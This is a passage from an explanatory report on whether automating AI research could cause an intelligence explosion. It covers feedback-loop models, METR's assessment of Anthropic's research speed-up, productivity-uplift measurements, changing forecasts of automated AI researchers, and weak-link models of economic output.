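Under full automation, if doubling the software doubles the research effort, the product of the second and third quantities is 1, and the condition becomes λ/β > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double the company's research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent.

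Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, so the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. At that rate, a doubling of software raises research effort by only about half. But the threshold is sensitive to the return to research. If that return were 1.4 instead of 1, a gain of 11 percent per point would be enough. The researchers also expect the 9 percent to rise as AI becomes more useful in research.

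*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback loops outside software. Research in one sector can make research in another more productive, as when better AI helps engineers design better chips and those chips run more AI. Higher economic output also funds more research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

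An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that software and chips improve together. Suppose that making software 1 percent better raises the yearly gains in software by 0.8 percent, that making chips 1 percent better raises them by another 0.3 percent, and that the same is true of chips with the roles reversed. If only software improved, its growth rate would fall, because its yearly gains would grow more slowly than its level. The same would happen if only chips improved. If both improve by 1 percent, the yearly gains in each rise by 1.1 percent, which is faster than their levels, so growth accelerates.

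In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. That figure describes how the equations behave without the limits that would stop such growth, but it suggests that a weak software feedback loop might not need much help from automation in other sectors.

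The economic loop is probably slower than the software loop, because companies need time to earn money and build data centres. But it can operate inside a single company long before it affects a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI already earns AI companies money, which they spend on more chips and data.

The models are less independent than their number suggests. Tom Davidson co-wrote three of the works discussed so far, and Basil Halperin co-wrote two. Where the models agree, they do so partly because the same few researchers are using similar equations and much of the same data.

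### Scarce computing power

A company with 20 million automated researchers and the same chips as before would have very little computing power for each researcher's experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only about 10 percent on the final training of models it released. If additional researchers mostly wait for chips, adding more of them will achieve little.

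The main question is whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. Suppose a useful experiment always needs a thousandth of the computing power of the largest training run. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in that case. More efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion.

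But experiments may not have to grow in this way. Researchers have already predicted how large models will perform by extrapolating from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. They could also favour projects that need more thought and fewer experiments. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that there are possible workarounds for costly experiments, but the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

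A related difficulty is that some discoveries only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is much better than older designs when developers have a lot of computing power but only slightly better when they have little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training computing power *T*:

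*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In such a world, millions of automated researchers could make brilliant discoveries, but their company couldn't use them until it had more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest in reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips, which gave them little reason to look for other kinds. A company that couldn't get more chips would look for those other kinds. A good test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or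 both.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In fields from agriculture to computer hardware, researchers have needed ever more effort to keep progress steady. AI research probably has the same problem, but automation could increase the supply of researchers unusually fast. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated research workforce would grow that much in months or years.

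Whether this is enough depends on *r*. The best available estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, so progress would accelerate in all three. But their 90 percent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the data are also compatible with a loop that fades.

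Chan and colleagues take the average exponents from this work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and work out how fast progress could become:

- Each doubling of software takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40) ≈ 0.76 times as long as the last.
- The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace.
- After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as it is today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

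A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. If the true values of both exponents were half as large, *r* would be the same and progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take about 0.87 times as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Even an exactly correct estimate of *r* can therefore leave the speed of an explosion uncertain by a factor of two or more.

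The true value of *r* may be lower than these estimates, because they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on having more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true value higher. The measure of research labour is crude, since Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published papers in each area. Economists have tested these equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year, so using them for much faster growth is a large extrapolation.

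### Training time

Even an AI with an excellent idea for its successor has to wait while the successor trains, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. A company can make some improvements without this wait by giving an existing model further training or better tools. A tenfold gain in training efficiency could cut a 90-day run to nine days or produce a better model in the same 90 days, but the company can't get the full benefit of both.

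Ord shows that this delay can keep growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it is three months, there are 40 generations in a decade. Each might bring a larger improvement than the last, so growth could be faster than exponential, but 40 finite improvements can't produce an infinite result. The simple model reaches infinity in 15 years only because it assumes every improvement feeds back into research instantly.

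For a true singularity, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. If one generation took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, an endless series of generations would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the loop without limit. He considers a different course plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
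2. AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time stops falling, and progress continues at a steady but much faster exponential rate.
4. AI approaches some upper limit on its ability, and progress levels off.

Progress in the second phase could still be very fast. If automation made research ten times faster and then had no further effect, a company would make a decade of ordinary progress every year. The training-time objection is therefore a good argument against infinite growth but a weaker one against very rapid growth.

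Ord's result is also a reason to be cautious about thresholds such as the 15 percent figure. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the entire future course of the loop, including how far the generation time can fall. Crossing the threshold for a few months would be evidence that an explosion had begun, but it wouldn't prove that it would continue.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose people must do a tenth of the work on every research project and can't do it any faster. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a project would still take a tenth of its former time, so research could become at most ten times faster. If people's share fell to a hundredth, the limit would rise to a hundred times. How much AI research can accelerate therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

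Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their more elaborate model, where bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough. This counters the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks must always prevent explosive growth, but it doesn't show that automation will advance that quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no good data on which research tasks will remain difficult.

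Cunningham and colleagues think uneven automation is likely to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model costs $100 million, half of it for a process AI is good at improving and half for one it isn't. A hundredfold improvement in the first process cuts its cost from $50 million to $500,000, but the total is still $50.5 million. Progress is fast for a while and then nearly stops, unless AI also gets better at improving the second process.

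AI is expected to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with designing new kinds of model, where a convincing test can be expensive. Some of the easier improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip.

### From more researchers to better ones

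Even if the loop overcomes all these obstacles, the company might not have a superintelligence. When *S* measures how efficiently AI runs, as in the simple model, the loop increases only the number of AI researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". It could leave a company with billions of researchers, none of them better than the best human researcher, which would still be scaled automation.

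To get general superintelligence, the company would have to use some of that labour to make its AI more capable. Chan and colleagues also model this case, by letting *S* measure how efficiently the company can train AI, so that an improvement leads to a more capable system instead of more copies. The equation stays the same if gains in ability are worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". This assumption may well be too cautious, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. In that case, making the AI more capable would strengthen the loop more than adding copies would.

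AI systems that get better at AI research could still be ordinary at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do other economically valuable work. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback loop to accelerate. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer.

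Data are one reason the rest might lag behind. An AI can propose a change to a training program, run it and learn from the result, all within the data centre. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Better algorithms would help an AI learn more from each experiment on living cells, but would not make the cells grow faster.

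Progress in a narrow area could also lead to broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that is only trying to score well on research benchmarks and discovers an algorithm that can learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. A company might then use that algorithm to quickly train AI for medicine, law or management. This would be the most direct route from large numbers of automated researchers to a general superintelligence, but no model of the loop can show that such a discovery will happen.

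Even a broad intelligence explosion could end well below the highest possible level of intelligence. Ord lists several limits that might stop it, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, which omits much of what people know but never write down. So two companies could each go through an explosion and end up with AI of quite different abilities, depending on which limit each reached first.

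## How far has AI already sped up AI research?

Whether automated research can accelerate itself depends partly on how much AI helps researchers now. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, which covers only Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

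### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

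The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

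That interval accounts only for noise within one way of analysing the data. When METR made other reasonable choices, for example about how hard each test is, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean some of the apparent growth since then is not real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the comparison and could make 1.4 too low. Overall, METR settled on "around twice" and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

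All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, which mostly have clear goals and checkable answers. METR is unsure how closely the scores track ability at messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models already get nearly everything right), which leaves less room to measure further progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration in AI progress, but thinks other factors probably played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. AI does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that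 would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and the evidence for ruling out training compute. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that even Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain.

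METR also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. None of this is evidence that the estimate is wrong, but the public has to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

Anthropic's estimate was not far from METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

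A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

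### Faster progress and faster workers

On METR's main figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the same figure from METR's assessment. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6.

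Making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making workers 1.7 times as productive, because research labour is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case of a full doubling. (Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment.)

1. More capable models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of past progress, 2.5 times as fast is enough.
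2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it with no extra chips therefore takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, researchers need still more labour just to keep it up.

It is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI, so Cotra allows for algorithms improving only two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour. With the third step included, the estimate for today is about ten times.

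The same reasoning works in the other direction. Let *u* be the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research workers. With equal weights throughout, and leaving out the third step:

overall speed-up = (1 + √*u*) / 2

If *u* is 1.7, overall progress is only about 1.15 times as fast. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a *u* of about 5.8. That figure depends heavily on the square root, which is assumed rather than measured. If labour matters less than experiments, so that the exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the required *u* rises to nearly 19. With an exponent of 0.7, it falls to 3.5.

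A tenfold uplift is also different from having ten times as many workers. Cotra compares it to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research tenfold however many people it hired. Workers who think faster still have to wait for other things. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have finished the atomic bomb in half the time.

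Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models now make them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to ten. The agreement is only weak support, because the ten comes from a very simple model and the twelve from people's impressions of their own work.

### What other measurements show

The most careful experiments found much lower figures, but they involved different people and earlier tools. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In February, METR (2026) reported the results of a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers from the original study (a speed-up of about 1.2 times)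 and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones (about 1.04 times). Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the developers who gain most from AI were the least willing to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Each of those would have counted as a tenfold speed-up, so leaving out even a few could lower the measured speed-up a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made taking part less attractive. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they had trouble recording how long a task took.

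An experiment on separate coding tasks would miss much of what matters at an AI company. Anthropic's staff use newer models with far more computing power, and they choose experiments as well as write code.

Staff surveys cover more of this work, but they depend on people guessing what they would have achieved without AI. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic benefits as much from AI as it would from having every technical employee do everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. The post calls that very unlikely.

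A rough cross-check also suggests that four was too high. One version of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, which requires an uplift of only about 2 by the formula above.

METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

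The trend in the surveys may be more informative than the level. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That rise would be real if people exaggerated by about the same factor each time, but misleading if their enthusiasm grew as the models improved.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since AI can write more lines without doing more useful work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nonetheless argues that the increase implies an uplift above 2 for researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with this argument, which assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025.

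In September 2026, Anthropic also reported an estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If Claude did a fixed 26 percent of the old workload instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would take 74 percent of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, and Claude may lead many projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might misjudge who led a project.

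These measurements conflict less than they seem to. A speed-up of 1.2 for open-source programmers in late 2025 is compatible with a much larger one for Anthropic's researchers a year later. But no two measure the same thing at the same time, so it is hard to use one to correct another.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Its evidence comes from public models, whereas the assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on internal data. The update therefore supports the view that progress is rapid, but it can't replace the redacted evidence about what is causing the acceleration.

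### A year of changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates three times in 2026, making them earlier each time. The first two revisions concern the Automated Coder, the milestone for fully automated coding.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts more than a year earlier, mainly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He now thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, with 80 percent reliability.

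*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecasting method that starts from coding uplift. It assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 at the time of the update, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

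The starting value has a large effect. If today's uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff had said, the same calculation would give September 2027. If it were 1.2, as in METR's more favourable experimental result, it would give May 2029. The forecasters combined this method with others and with their own judgement:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
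| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead's median in August was January 2029. The ranges around these medians were very wide. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The November update was a much bigger change. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, there was a chance of under 4 percent that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. After METR's assessment, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all of a company's AI research, to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance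 of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
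| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence, because they draw heavily on METR's assessment and on Anthropic's reports about itself. An error in either would shift several dates at once.

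The earliest date has a further weakness. The forecasters got it by discarding every simulation that didn't fit METR's figure, which for most versions of their model meant nearly all of them. In the remaining runs, AI research happens to take off unusually quickly. If something outside the model caused the recent acceleration, such as a one-time improvement in training methods, these are the wrong runs to keep. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they describe their analysis of why the model had been wrong as highly preliminary.

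### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027*, the group's scenario from April 2025, made dated predictions that the group has since graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and by August they put it at 70 to 90 percent.

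The results were mixed. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. The overall figure depends on how the graders average the results. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while counting each one separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

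The scenario had AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the transition would start 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In November the same group said that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, while the grades average benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures. Still, in February Lifland and Kokotajlo had marked AI-driven acceleration as one of the areas behind schedule, because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The change from behind to ahead in nine months shows how poorly anyone could measure uplift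 before METR's visit, and perhaps how quickly uplift grew.

### Doubts about 2027

Several people who accept that progress has sped up think the November update goes too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend.

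Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. One of his objections is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while the forecast of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI also depends on that research producing AI that is good at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often doubt this step, partly because data from other fields may be hard to collect. METR's evidence doesn't cover this step. The objection is much stronger against the 35 to 65 percent forecast than against the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs no ability outside AI research.

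Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can buy more chips for experiments while its training runs grow at the old rate. If that happened, Anthropic's researchers could have made faster progress without being much more productive, and the tenfold uplift Cotra infers would be too high.

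*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. Extrapolations from capability scores put the length of tasks AI can complete with 80 percent reliability at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The path in *AI 2027* puts it at more than 110 times either figure. Naam adds that the gap widened between June and October. This counts mainly against forecasts that start from task length, as the April update did, and less against METR's estimate, which measures how fast scores rise. It also supports METR's warning that progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier ones.

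Forecasters outside this debate had given sustained acceleration fairly low odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before METR's assessment, includes pilot forecasts of the chance that AI makes six years of progress in two. AI forecasting experts put it at 20 percent, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, put it at 8 percent.

Making six years of progress in two years requires an average of three times the old pace. If METR is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in the first year of its acceleration, so it would need to make four more in the second. If it stayed at twice the old pace, it would make only four years of progress in two. The pilot forecasts may use a different baseline, so the comparison is loose, but a doubled pace does not by itself prove the superforecasters wrong.

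### A faster pace or an accelerating one

The available evidence fits at least three accounts of Anthropic's progress. The company may have made a temporary jump, moved to a faster pace that will last, or begun to accelerate in the way an intelligence explosion requires.

The case for a jump centres on Mythos, a class of Claude models larger than the earlier Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that if Mythos Preview used more computing power than the usual trend predicts, later models may return to a slower pace, though perhaps still a faster one than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit this reading but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found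 that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well, so a mixture of a jump and faster growth is still possible.

A lasting speed-up is even harder to distinguish from a continuing acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's index is now rising by 29 points a year. In six months it would gain about 14.5 points if that pace holds, and about 17 if the pace doubles every year. The difference is less than 3 points, while dprkay finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what are probably two versions of the same model. After a full year the gains would be 29 and 42 points, which would be much easier to tell apart if the tests were still hard enough to measure them.

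A steady pace of progress wouldn't prove that AI had stopped contributing to it, because AI's contribution might be only enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks that more capable models add far more research labour than he had expected, and that the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would stop extra labour from helping. But chips could still become a bottleneck later, and some new algorithms may work only at scales that a company can't yet afford. Davidson greatly revised his estimate of when AI research will be automated, but only moderately revised his estimate of whether an explosion would follow. He calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

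Some observations over the next year or two would help to decide between these accounts:

- **The pace on harder tests.** If scores on new, unsaturated benchmarks rise faster each half-year, while computing power grows no faster than before, progress is accelerating. A straight line would suggest a lasting speed-up, and a return towards 15 points a year would suggest a temporary jump.
- **Computing power for experiments.** Anthropic could show an auditor how much it used each month. If this grew much faster after October 2025, chips explain part of what METR attributed to AI.
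- **Timing.** If AI is driving progress, each stronger internal model should be followed, after some delay, by faster research at the company that uses it. The same pattern should appear at OpenAI and Google.
- **Work without people.** AI that regularly made major improvements to the most important parts of training on its own would remove the human work that now limits the loop. METR had not seen this by October.

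Tracking progress on messy work would answer Tadepalli's question about breadth. If AI research keeps accelerating but the length of real tasks that AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google rises slowly, the feedback loop may exist only for work that a computer can check.

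## How much can output grow while some work still needs people?

An AI company could keep accelerating its own research while most of its customers still depended on human workers. Economists can use a simple rule to estimate how small improvements affect total output. But when AI makes whole categories of work almost free, they need a model that includes *weak links*, the necessary tasks that machines have not taken over.

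### Hulten's rule

The simple rule comes from the economist Charles Hulten:

productivity gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of an economy's costs and AI halves the cost of bookkeeping. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 1 percent fewer resources, and use the freed resources to produce something else. An improvement, however large, has little effect on total output if it applies to only a small part of the economy.

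Daron Acemoglu applied this rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four numbers he used:

- AI can affect tasks that account for 20 percent of GDP.
- Companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks.
- AI will cut labour costs on the automated tasks by 27 percent on average.
- Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of this work.

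Multiplying the four numbers gives a gain of 0.66 percent in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent into the same formula and got 6.8 percent, about ten times as much. Most of the difference comes from the first two numbers, which concern how much work AI will take over. The cost saving on each task accounts for much less of it.

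Acemoglu's estimate reflects the AI of early 2024. In June of that year, AI had a 50 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person about 11 minutes. By mid-2026, the task length at that success rate had risen to 12 hours, according to METR data cited in Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). Anyone repeating Acemoglu's calculation today would probably choose higher numbers for the first two inputs.

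The official statistics don't yet show a large gain, though. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, note that US productivity growth has stayed close to its historical average despite the surge in AI investment. They consider this consistent with an early phase in which companies spend heavily on training and reorganisation before they benefit. It is also consistent with Acemoglu's estimate, so the statistics can't yet show which explanation is right.

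### A ceiling on output

Hulten's rule becomes unreliable when the change is large. If half of all work became free, the rule would imply a saving of 50 percent, so the same workers could produce twice as much. That is correct only if the economy must use all tasks in fixed proportions. Otherwise, companies and consumers can use more of whatever has become cheap, and output rises further.

How much further output can grow depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the others. They spend a smaller share of their money on it, so the tasks that haven't become cheaper take up more of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude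 that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Farms, for example, became so productive that food production is now a small part of the economy, and doubling their productivity again would add much less to total output than it once did.

Whenever σ is below 1, every task is a potential weak link. In the standard model with equally important tasks, total output is:

*Y* = (average of *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

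where *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*. If σ is 0.5, the exponents are both −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the tasks. Imagine 100 workers and ten tasks:

1. Ten workers do each task and produce 10 units of it, so total output is 10.
2. AI makes five of the tasks free and unlimited. The average of 1/*Y*ᵢ falls from 1/10 to 1/20, because those five tasks now contribute zero. Output doubles to 20.
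3. The 50 workers who did those tasks move to the other five, which now have 20 workers each. Output doubles again, to 40.

In general, if a share *a* of tasks becomes free, removing those weak links multiplies output by (1−*a*)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Moving the workers puts 1/(1−*a*) times as many people on each remaining task, which multiplies output by the same factor. Together:

highest possible output ÷ original output = (1−*a*)^(−1/(1−σ))

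| σ | Half of tasks free | 90 percent free | 99 percent free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 10 times | 2,150 times | 4.6 million times |

The top row shows the same limit that the remaining human tasks place on the speed of a research project. When σ is 1 or higher, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to raise output without limit.

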